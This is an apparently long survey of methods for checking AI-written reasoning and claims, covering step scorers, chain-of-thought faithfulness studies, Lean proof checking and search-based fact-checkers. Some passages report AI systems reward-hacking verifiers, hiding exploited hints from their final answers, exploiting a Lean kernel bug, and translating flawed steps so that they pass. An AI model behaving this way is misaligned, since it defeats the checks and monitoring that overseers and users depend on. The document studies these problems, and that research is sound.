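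Real errors aren't independent, since one misunderstanding can spoil several steps. Also, a wrong step doesn't always produce a wrong answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes models that made mistakes in their chain of thought, the reasoning they write before an answer, and still answered correctly. The 60% is therefore the chance that the argument is sound, which can be lower than the chance that the answer is right.

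### Asking the questions afresh

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) describes an early method in which the model writes a draft, lists questions that would test the facts in it, answers those questions and then rewrites the draft. When the user asked for politicians born in New York, for example, ChatGPT's list included Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg. Its answers to separate questions about where each of them was born were Chicago, Queens and Boston, so it removed Clinton and Bloomberg.

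The method works best if the model can't see its draft while it answers the questions, because models tend to repeat text that is already in their context. In a test on biographies written by Llama 65B, an automatic fact-checker rated 55.9% of the facts in the original drafts as right. This rose to 60.8% when the model wrote the questions and answers in one go, 63.7% when it answered each question separately, and 71.4% when it also compared each answer with the draft in a separate step. The biographies became shorter, from an average of 16.6 facts to 12.3. The average number of right facts stayed at roughly nine, while the number of wrong ones fell from about seven to between three and four.

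Much of the gain came from facts that the model could produce but hadn't used. On list questions like the one about politicians, only about 17% of the names in the drafts were right, yet the model answered about 70% of the separate questions correctly. Open questions worked better than yes-or-no questions. The researchers noticed that ChatGPT tended to confirm the claim in a yes-or-no question whether or not the claim was true.

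All the answers still come from the model's memory. Without outside data, the method may confirm a wrong answer, as *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out.

### Scoring each step

Derived results, such as the solution to a maths problem, are most naturally checked step by step. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) had people label 800,000 steps in 75,000 model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral. The team then trained a version of GPT-4 to predict the probability that each step is right. They scored each solution by multiplying these probabilities, as in the ten-step example.

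To test the scorer, researchers generated up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems and had the scorer pick one. It picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of the problems, more than either a majority vote among the solutions or a scorer trained only on whether final answers were right. Its lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On 234 questions from newer science and maths exams, with 100 solutions each, the step-by-step scorer reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the scorer trained on final answers and 61.3% for the majority vote.

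Labeling each step gives more information than labeling only the final answer. A wrong final answer shows that the reasoning contains a mistake but not where it is, and a right one can lead the scorer to reward bad reasoning that happened to reach it.

A step score locates a suspected error but doesn't explain it. Multiplying the step scores also penalizes length, as the total probability of an answer does. Thirty sound steps at 0.98 each give 0.55, while four such steps plus a doubtful one at 0.65 give 0.60. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reviews research finding that such scorers typically fail on problems harder than their training problems and do worse than models prompted to write a critique. If developers use a scorer to train another model, that model may also learn to exploit the scorer's quirks, a form of reward hacking that *VeriGate*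 (2026) describes.

### Writing a critique before the verdict

Many newer verifiers write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026), the verifier reads a problem and a solution with numbered steps, writes a critique, and names the first wrong step, if there is one. It can fail by accepting a wrong step or rejecting a right one.

Suppose someone asks what age Marie Curie reached in the year of her second Nobel Prize, and a model gives this argument:

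1. Curie was born in 1867.
2. She won her second Nobel Prize in 1903.
3. 1903 − 1867 = 46.
4. So she turned 46 that year.

A critic that checks each step should catch the subtraction error in step 3, where the difference should be 36. Once the model corrects the subtraction, it concludes that Curie turned 36, and every step follows from the ones before it. The answer is still wrong because it relies on the false premise in step 2. Curie won her first prize in 1903 and her second in 1911, the year she turned 44. A critic that checks only whether each step follows will accept the argument. To catch the error, it must also check whether each premise is true, and it needs the right date to do that.

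Verifiers also need a rule for the steps after a mistake. The instructions in *PRISM* (2026) and *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) count a step as wrong if it depends on an earlier error. Under this rule, a critic rejects steps 2, 3 and 4 if it has the information about 1911, even though the subtraction is now correct. Otherwise, it rejects none of the steps.

A false premise is easier to catch when the correct one is in the question. In one problem from Lightman and colleagues' data, a fraction equals 2/5 and its denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator, so the numerator is 14. A solver who misreads "7 less" as "7 more" writes x/(3x + 7) = 2/5 and, with correct algebra, gets x = −14. Substituting −14 back into that equation doesn't reveal the mistake, since −14/−35 is 2/5. To find it, a critic has to compare the equation with the wording of the problem,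 but needs no outside knowledge.

When a model checks recalled facts, writing a critique helps it use what it knows. *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida, 2025) tested this by having a model change one detail in true sentences, such as making the Scottish musician Paul Mounsey Irish, and then asking the same model whether each sentence contained misinformation. GPT-3.5 Turbo caught 21.9% of the false sentences when it answered at once and 58.2% when it first went through the sentence part by part. About 84% of the sentences it flagged were false in both cases. With the written reasoning, it caught more than 80% of errors about geography and companies but fewer than 40% of those about people and entertainment, and it did better on subjects that more people look up on Wikipedia. GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model and the errors were planted, so the pattern is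 more informative than the exact rates.

### Looking for errors, then checking them

A critic has to search the whole argument for mistakes and decide whether each suspicion is justified. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) splits these jobs between two components in a system called OSVerify. The first proposes as many specific errors as it can and explains why each might invalidate the solution. The second checks each proposed error separately to decide whether it is real and serious. The first component can propose errors liberally because the second filters out false alarms.

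In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, Liu (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error in a number theory paper over 12 rounds of review. OSVerify, which uses this division of labour, found one with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This shows that a strong model can read an argument repeatedly and miss a mistake that a more directed search finds. With GPT-6 Astra, OSVerify also found mistakes in each of 11 mathematical preprints written by OpenAI's internal model. Liu works on the system and chose these cases to illustrate it, so they don't show how often it raises false alarms.

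Claim-Level Reliability Assessment narrows the search further by attacking only the claims on which an answer depends. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Reliability Assessment for Efficient Test-Time Reasoning*, have a model solve the same problem 32 times. With each solution, the model lists five decisive claims, for example that a certain number is prime. The same model then sees the problem and the five claims, without the solution or the final answer, and tries to refute each claim. The weight of the solution is

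r = (number of claims not refuted ÷ 5)⁵.

A solution with no refuted claims has a weight of 1. One refutation reduces the weight to 0.33 and two reduce it to 0.08. The method adds the weights of all solutions that reach the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total.

In the paper's example, five of eight solutions give 4,193,821 and three give the correct answer, 2,851, so a majority vote picks the wrong answer. If the model refutes two claims in each of the five wrong solutions and none in the others, the correct answer wins with a weighted total of 3 against 0.39.

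Xu and colleagues compared the method with a vote among 64 solutions, which takes the same number of calls to the model. Gemma-4-12B's accuracy rose from 76.7% to 88.8% on one maths competition and by 7 to 12 percentage points on three other sets of problems, though the model also wrote more text. Qwen3.5-27B, which was already above 90% on three of the four sets, gained between 0 and 2.6 points. GPT-OSS-20B gained up to 4.7 points and lost 0.4 points on one set, while producing over a third less text. When this model had produced the right answer but the vote had selected a different one, the method recovered the right answer about 37% of the time.

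A claim that survives hasn't been refuted, but it may still be false. If the model has wrongly learned that Curie's second Nobel Prize came in 1903, it will probably fail to reject that claim in every solution. The method also can't find a correct answer that is missing from all 32 solutions.

### Can a model correct itself?

In early experiments, self-correction made models less accurate. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review their answer and answer again, with no outside feedback. GPT-4's accuracy on school arithmetic fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

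Previous studies had reported gains because they used the answer key to stop the model from revising once its answer was right. Under that rule a model can't change a right answer to a wrong one, so even random second guesses would raise its score. Without the key, GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Huang and colleagues concluded that models couldn't properly judge their own reasoning. Debate among copies of a model didn't solve the problem. Three copies debating for two rounds, with nine responses in all, scored 83.0% on school arithmetic, while a simple vote among nine separate answers scored 88.2%.

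Chain-of-Verification improved answers in the same year, also without outside feedback. The two results are compatible because Dhuliawala and colleagues hid the draft and asked new, simpler questions, while Huang and colleagues showed models their own answers and asked them to look for problems. According to *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), self-correction gets worse when the model checking an answer has the same blind spots as the model that wrote it, and it can't fill gaps in the model's knowledge.

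Reasoning models are much better than other models at finding mistakes. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tested whether models could identify the first wrong step in a flawed piece of reasoning. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model located that step correctly. o3 is a reasoning model, unlike GPT-4. The two Qwen3 models are the same size, but only the "Thinking" version is a reasoning model.

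| Task | GPT-4 | o3 | Qwen3 30B Instruct | Qwen3 30B Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing brackets | 17.1 | 88.7 | 15.2 | 38.1 |
| Logical deduction | 40.7 | 82.7 | 57.2 | 76.8 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 44.0 | 91.0 | 76.0 | 76.4 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 62.3 | 92.0 | 82.9 | 83.8 |
| Sorting words | 35.0 | 64.3 | 2.8 | 50.8 |

The Qwen3 pair is the fairer comparison. Its reasoning model is far ahead on three tasks and almost level on two, so some of the gap between GPT-4 and o3 must have causes other than reasoning.

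Von Recum and colleagues also tested how nine reasoning models respond to errors and distractions in their reasoning. They cut off reasoning partway that had led to a right answer, inserted a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact or irrelevant text, and let the model continue. In nearly all cases, most continuations still reached the right answer. The models often recovered after expressions of doubt such as "wait" or "let me check". Paraphrasing the reasoning removed many of these expressions and lowered accuracy, although the content was the same. Irrelevant or misleading text sometimes more than tripled the length of the reasoning.

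The test used only problems that all nine models could solve, so it measures recovery from slips rather than ignorance. Huang and colleagues tested something different, asking for a second answer after the first was complete. But the results still weaken their explanation, at least for problems within a model's ability, because these models detected errors in their reasoning.

### When the written reasoning is not the real reason

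A model may write a persuasive argument that has little to do with how it reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines a chain of thought as faithful if its steps correspond to the process that produced the answer. Researchers can't easily observe that process, so they change something and see what happens to the answer.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether models depend on their written reasoning by changing it. According to *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026), the changes included cutting the reasoning short, adding mistakes, rewording it and replacing it with filler. If the answer stays the same when the reasoning is missing or wrong, the model probably didn't depend on it. How much models relied on their reasoning varied greatly between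 tasks, and on most tasks larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning.

Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a model switched to the hinted answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Models that learned to exploit hints for reward through reinforcement learning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

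Young repeated the experiment with 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. Each answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of six hints, all of which pointed to a wrong answer. One hint was that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, and another was that the answer came from unauthorized access to the answer key. Models switched to the answer suggested by a written hint in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged the answer-key hint 79.4% of the time and the professor hint 53.9% of the time. The rate was 35.5% when the hint was that the model had given the same answer before.

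These rates depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this experiment, nearly twice its earlier result. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Grading the same cases in a different way gave an overall rate of 82.6%.

In a simpler keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning mentioned the hint, compared with about 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Users who see only the final answer would rarely learn about the hint.

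Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that a model may answer yes to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?", with an argument for each. In another example, a model asked to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time. In its reasoning, it explained the choice by the show's popularity, but the researchers think this explanation misses the real cause.

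Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found that the written steps matter more on harder tasks. They took correct answers, made one reasoning step wrong, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. For Gemma-2-9B, the altered step led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school arithmetic, 22.3% on general-knowledge exams and 40.9% on hard reasoning puzzles. The model's normal accuracy on these sets was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%. The type of error doesn't explain the difference, because even among numerical errors, wrong answers were about 16 times as frequent in hard multi-step arithmetic as in school arithmetic. This fits the wider pattern reported in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well.

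Jia and Mu consider this a problem for anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning. On easy tasks the reasoning reveals little about the answer, and on hard tasks an error spreads before a monitor can step in. The spread of errors is less serious for a reader who checks a finished argument, because that reader can reject it before acting on it. The three models tested had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and errors spread less in the one trained to reason.

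### Judging an argument on its merits

Supporters of step-by-step checking can accept all of this and still argue that an argument's origin doesn't matter, just as a proof is still valid if a student copied it. If the premises are true and each step follows, the conclusion is true, whatever happened inside the model. The hints in Young's experiment always pointed to wrong answers, so any argument for those answers had to contain a false premise, a bad step or a gap. A competent reader could find the flaw without knowing about the hint.

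Checking the reasoning step by step is most useful when a result is derived from premises the reader already has, as in a mathematical proof or a calculation from figures in the question. It also works for claims about what a document says, if the argument quotes the passage and the reader has the document. It helps much less with recalled facts, since any argument for "Curie won her second prize in 1903" would rest on other recalled facts.

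Judgments and forecasts are even harder to check, because a list of true considerations can be one-sided. A model that calls a contract safe because the user seems to want that answer may give five accurate points in its favour and leave out the clause that matters, so a reader who confirms all five can still be misled. The reply fails completely when the claim is about the model's own reasons. For example, the claim that popularity explains the choice of *Phineas and Ferb* is about how the model made that choice.

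The reply also works better for critiques that report an error than for those that report none. Anyone can check "Step 3 is wrong because 1903 − 1867 is 36" by doing the subtraction, regardless of how the critic arrived at it. The value of "I found no errors" depends on how thoroughly the critic searched, so faithfulness matters again. A long critique is weak evidence of a thorough search, because models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, which *Legibility is Not Interpretability* describes as "performative". A reader can rely more on a report of no errors if the procedure guarantees a check of every step, as a proof checker does for arguments in a formal language.

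## What formal logic and machine-checked proof can settle

A proof assistant is a program that checks whether a conclusion follows from stated axioms by the rules of logic alone, as Plus' *Kevin Buzzard and Big Proof* (2025) explains. Someone translates a claim and an argument for it into a formal language, in which every expression has one exact meaning. The program then checks every step and either accepts or rejects the argument, so there is no confidence score to calibrate. A language model can try thousands of wrong proofs at little risk to the user, because the program rejects them.

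### A proof in two lines

Lean is a proof assistant that many mathematicians use. Here is a complete theorem in it:

```
theorem transitivity (a b c : ℝ) (p : a > b) (q : b > c) : a > c :=
  lt_trans q p
```

The first line states that for any real numbers a, b and c, if a > b (an assumption named p) and b > c (named q), then a > c. The second line proves this using `lt_trans`, a theorem in Lean's library which proves that if x < y and y < z, then x < z. Lean checks that the theorem applies to p and q and gives the stated conclusion. Assumption q means c < b and p means b < a, so the theorem gives c < a, which is how Lean defines a > c.

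Lean would reject the second line if it were `lt_trans p q`. Since p is b < a, the next argument must be a fact of the form "a is less than something", and q isn't one. Lean would also reject the original proof if the stated conclusion were c > a.

A small program inside Lean, called the kernel, does the final check on a proof. If the kernel is correct, mistakes in the tools that help people write proofs can't let a false theorem through. But in July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, that relied on a bug in the kernel. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), a malicious program could use the bug to get any statement accepted. The developers, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, say the bug was fixed one hour after it was reported.

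A separately written checker, nanoda, didn't have this bug, although Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both this bug and a different one in nanoda. A proof written in good faith is unlikely to trigger such a bug. A model that is rewarded for accepted proofs might look for one, so independent checkers matter more when an AI wrote the proof.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians didn't know whether speeds in a smooth three-dimensional flow could grow without limit in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that they can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof some 88 hours after the effort began. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean and verify it.

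OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler* describes two theorems checked in Lean. The first is that, for every positive viscosity, there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts for all time. The second is a similar result for flows that repeat in space. Lean's check shows that both theorems follow from its axioms, and readers can rely on this without trusting the agents or understanding their argument.

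But people still had to judge whether these were the right theorems. OpenAI says they are alternatives C and D in the official description of the problem by the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for solving it. Confirming this means comparing the Lean definitions of terms such as "smooth" and "solution" with the institute's. This comparison takes far less work than reading the proof but is easy to get wrong. In a January discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2026), Tomas Skrivan recalled that an earlier public set of Lean statements of the prize problems was mostly AI-generated and had "lots of issues".

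The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), published three days after the proof, described the problem as "apparently" settled and left the evaluation and the credit to a deliberately slow process. People also have to decide what the result means physically, because Lean checked a theorem about the equations, not whether the equations describe real fluids. OpenAI interprets the result as a breakdown in how the equations model a fluid, since no real fluid can move infinitely fast.

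*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the argument that OpenAI published in ordinary mathematical prose with the Lean version and finds that the two differ. To control a certain number of derivatives of one function, a lemma in OpenAI's paper uses four additional derivatives of another, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and its proof sums a different series. Elsewhere, both an estimate and the method of proving it differ. Bastounis and colleagues argue that Lean's check covers only the theorem and the Lean proof, so OpenAI's paper needs the same review as any other, but they don't claim that it is wrong.

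They show how this happens with a simpler theorem: x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a "proof" based on the incorrect factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. This correctly established that the theorem is true, but someone checking the original argument, such as a teacher marking it, could easily have concluded that the argument was valid too.

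A checked proof also doesn't have to explain anything. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks three results from November 2026 by how "digested" they are. Levent Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu have a readable proof of blowup for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Alpöge and Buckmaster's proof of Navier–Stokes blowup with no outside force has a clear strategy but still needs a proper write-up. Alpöge's proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which he produced with an internal AI model, exists only as an enormous Lean file, and mathematicians are working to extract its strategy.

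### Getting the statement right

A formal statement can look right but be wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. Lean accepts this statement as well-formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

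Anyone who tried to prove the statement would discover that mistake. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives faulty Lean versions of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set (such as the interval from 0 to 1, including both ends) attains its maximum. One is false for the empty set. Another is trivially true and has nothing to do with maxima, so a model could prove it and appear to have proved the real theorem.

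A formal proof may also cover less than the paper it accompanies. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. According to Xena, about 38 of these Lean files don't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that they did. One paper claims to prove Lech's 1960 multiplicity conjecture, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper.

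Checking a theorem's statement can be a large job. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetry groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena post reports no known careful check of the most intricate ones. The post describes the proof itself as the best evidence that the definitions are right. This makes sense for a classification, because a mistake in the list would probably make the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove. The reasoning does not cover mistakes that make a theorem trivial, because the theorem could still be proved.

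### How often automatic translation fails

Autoformalization uses a model to translate ordinary language into a formal language. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227 statements from university textbooks. They counted a translation as faithful if it compiled (Lean accepted it as well-formed) and two judge models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for matching the original. GPT-5.2 was therefore one of the judges of its own translations in the first three rows of the table, and it was the only judge in the last two.

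| System | Compiles | Judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with Lean's error messages | 89.4% | 55.9% |
| GPT-5.2 with error messages, search and a drafting tool | 87.2% | 57.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% |

Lean's error messages helped GPT-5.2 a great deal, but they also raised the number of translations that compiled but were not judged faithful from 9 to 76. A model can get rid of an error message by changing what the statement means. Human reviewers examined all 67 such translations from the system that had every tool and confirmed that 54 were wrong, so at least 27% of that system's compiling translations were mistranslations.

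One of them concerned a set of matrices that is closed under products and inverses and so must contain the identity matrix. A zero matrix has no inverse in ordinary mathematics, but Lean's library assigns it the inverse 0 so that the operation always has a result. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the Lean statement but doesn't contain the identity.

The newer models make far fewer errors. The judge rejected 54 compiling translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but a review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol found mistranslations in only 4 of them. Most of the other rejections were the judge's mistakes. The total error rate is unknown because nobody reviewed the translations that the judge accepted, and the models may have seen the textbooks in training. Still, the review shows that a fixed judge becomes less useful as translators improve.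 Zhang and colleagues calculate that if a judge rejects 10% of correct translations and accepts 10% of wrong ones, 79% of its rejections are correct when 30% of translations are wrong, but only 8% are correct when 1% are wrong.

Human translations aren't a perfect standard either. *ReForm* (2025) reports errors of meaning in 16.4% of the human-written Lean statements in miniF2F, a standard set of test problems, and in 38.5% of those in ProofNet, another such set.

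### Checking ordinary text

These rates are for textbook statements, nearly all of them true. A system that checks someone's reasoning must also translate false steps without making them true. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) took valid steps from mathematical solutions, altered them to make them invalid, and had eight systems translate both versions. If Lean could prove the translation of an altered step, the system had failed to preserve the error.

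They call this silent correction. In one case, the translator Kimina changed an unknown x from a real number to a natural number, although the problem assumed that 3ˣ = 5. No natural number satisfies that equation, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean could prove the false conclusion. All four translators trained specifically for this work often corrected errors silently, and those better at translating valid steps did it more. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, did it significantly less.

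*LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that checks students' proofs written in ordinary language by translating each step into Lean. It uses error messages to repair translations that don't compile, and can turn the Lean version back into ordinary language. Experts judged the result unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). In 12 cases, a student had made a small slip, such as leaving out a transpose so that the sizes of two matrices didn't match. The Lean version couldn't compile with the slip, so the system corrected it, despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning.

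Translation was therefore about ten times less reliable on the faulty steps that such a system is meant to catch. If the translation repairs a faulty step, that step can pass the proof check, which lowers the true negative rate. The student can compare the original with a translation back from Lean, but Bastounis and colleagues point out that this second translation can also be unfaithful. They also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical text is harder than any problem an algorithm can solve. That result is about the worst case, and the LeanSide figures are a better guide to everyday proofs.

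The same method can apply outside mathematics, to written rules precise enough to formalize. Suppose a shop takes back unused goods within 30 days, and its chatbot tells a customer that a kettle bought on 3 March can be returned until 2 April. A program can confirm the date from the rule. But whether a kettle boiled once is still "unused" depends on what the shop meant, and the program will apply whichever reading the translator chose when formalizing the rule.

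### Valid arguments with false premises

Even a perfect translation leaves the premises unchecked. The earlier argument about Marie Curie's age when she won her second Nobel Prize, with its wrong date of 1903, goes into Lean like this:

```
theorem age (born prize : ℤ) (h₁ : born = 1867) (h₂ : prize = 1903) :
    prize - born = 36 := by omega
```

`omega` is a tool that proves facts about whole-number arithmetic. Lean correctly accepts the theorem because it is conditional. If Curie was born in 1867 and won the prize in 1903, the difference is 36. The false claim appears when someone drops the "if" and reports that she turned 36 in the year she won the prize. With the right date, 1911, the difference is 44, and Lean would accept that version too.

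An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are. A valid argument with a false premise can have a false conclusion, or a true one by luck. The false date also implies that Curie won her second prize before 1920, which she did.

In pure mathematics the premises are axioms and definitions, so most of the remaining doubt is about the translation into a formal statement. When the premises are recalled facts, much of the doubt is about the premises. Suppose a reader is 99% sure of Curie's birth year, 90% sure of the prize year and 98% sure that the Lean statement matches the question. If the proof is valid, the answer can be wrong only if at least one of these is wrong, so the chance of a wrong answer is at most 1% + 10% + 2%, or 13%, whether or not the errors are independent. Checking the proof removes doubt about the subtraction, but the 10% doubt about the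 prize year remains until someone looks up the date.

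## The case for checking claims against outside evidence

Anyone can quickly look up the year of Marie Curie's second Nobel Prize, but neither a model's confidence nor its logic can establish the date. A model's confidence depends on the text it learned from, and a valid argument passes on any errors in its premises. People who favour outside checking conclude that a verifier must compare a claim about the world with a source. Their case is clearest for facts that change. If a state moves its voter registration deadline in June, a model that finished training in May can be certain of the old date and reason correctly from it.

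*FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023) measured how much a source helps a model check claims. ChatGPT judged the claims in biographies written by an older model, InstructGPT. People who checked the same biographies against Wikipedia found support for 42.5% of the claims. ChatGPT accepted 82.1% from memory, but only 47.6% when its prompt included relevant Wikipedia passages.

### One sentence, step by step

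Most systems of this kind split a text into single claims, rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, search for evidence, judge whether the evidence supports the claim, and combine the verdicts. For example, a system might check the sentence "He became an American citizen on 25 November 2023" in a biography of the fighter Glover Teixeira. The date comes from a biography by the AI search engine Perplexity that Min and colleagues use as an example, and it was still in the future when their paper appeared.

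The sentence contains three claims: that Teixeira became an American citizen, that this happened in 2023, and that the day was 25 November. A single verdict on the whole sentence would not show that part of it is right. This problem is common, since 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported facts.

Next, the system replaces "He" with "Glover Teixeira". Other missing context can be harder to spot than an unresolved pronoun. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) imagine a podcast about electric vehicles in which John Smith supports government regulations. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but a search might show that he opposes regulation of AI or healthcare, and the checker would wrongly reject the claim. Lost context can also lead a checker to the right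 verdict based on the wrong evidence. If a sentence calls Stephen Miller the architect of Trump's immigration policies, the claim "Miller has been described as an architect" could find support in an article about John Miller, who designs buildings. Metropolitansky and Larson's tool, Claimify, adds inferred context in brackets and drops a sentence if the surrounding text doesn't settle its meaning.

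The system then searches the web, or a fixed collection such as Wikipedia, and keeps the most relevant passages. Wikipedia dates Teixeira's citizenship to November 2020. A model compares this passage with each claim and labels the claim that he became a citizen "supported" and the year "contradicted". It labels the day "not found" because the passage gives only the month.

FActScore combines them with a simple fraction:

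score = number of supported facts ÷ number of facts.

"Contradicted" and "not found" both count as unsupported, so the sentence scores 1/3. A model's overall score is the average over all the biographies it wrote, excluding refusals.

The score depends on how finely the system splits the text. If it had kept the whole date as one claim, the score would be 1/2. Adding the claim "Glover Teixeira exists" to the original three would also raise the score to 1/2. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that splitting has no natural end, since even a claim about California's ban on plastic bags contains the claim that California exists. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule, under which a sentence fails if any part of it does. The fraction is convenient for comparing models, but someone relying on a sentence usually needs all of it to be true.

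### FActScore and SAFE

Min and colleagues first had people check model-written biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity, which searched the web before it wrote, 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the subjects became more obscure. Claims near the end of a biography were also less reliable than those near the beginning.

The human checks cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues built an automatic version. Its best variant for each system came within two percentage points of the human score. But these scores are averages, so opposite mistakes cancel out. A checker that wrongly accepts ten facts out of 100 and wrongly rejects ten others gives the right score, although a fifth of its verdicts are wrong. The researchers acknowledge that their checker is less reliable on individual facts.

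FActScore also doesn't measure omissions. In one of the paper's examples, a biography of Mary I of England is accurate but leaves out how she returned to the line of succession.

Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, in 2024. FActScore had passed each sentence to a model separately, which left many facts incomplete, and SAFE added a step to supply the missing context, according to *VeriFact* (2025). SAFE also replaced Wikipedia with Google Search, as *HalluLens* (2025) describes. Its companion score, F1@K, rewards completeness as well as accuracy. Precision is the share of an answer's facts that have support. Recall is the number of supported facts divided by K, the number a reader would want, up to a maximum of 1. F1 is their harmonic mean:

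F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

If K is 40, an answer with ten facts, all supported, has a recall of 0.25 and scores 0.4. An answer with 40 facts, 32 of them supported, scores 0.8.

SAFE agreed with the majority of three human checkers on 84.5% of facts, but took about 29 minutes and $0.49 per answer, according to *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025). A newer checker in the same paper agreed with people more often while making one search per fact instead of five. It searched Wikipedia first and Google only as a fallback. The paper's explanation is that the short extracts in Google's results often lack context and can mislead the model.

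### Newer checkers

A checker can save money by searching only when it needs to. In *FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024), the model gives a verdict if it is confident enough and otherwise searches again. This method performed slightly better than earlier systems and cut model costs by a factor of 7.6 and search costs by a factor of 16.5. However, a model may be confident in a false claim and never look it up. One pipeline in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) reduces this risk by skipping the search only when confidence exceeds 0.995. Another runs up to five rounds of search for each fact.

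Long research reports are harder to check than biographies because one report can contain hundreds of claims, and a specialist may need hours to verify a single one. Huang and colleagues built DeepFact-Eval, a checker that reads the whole report for context and searches for relevant documents. It summarizes each document, then runs follow-up queries about details the summary left out. If the evidence is still insufficient, it searches again, up to a set limit. On claims from such reports, its accuracy was 27.5 percentage points higher than SAFE's and 14.3 points higher than that of GPT Researcher, a research agent that the team adapted for checking.

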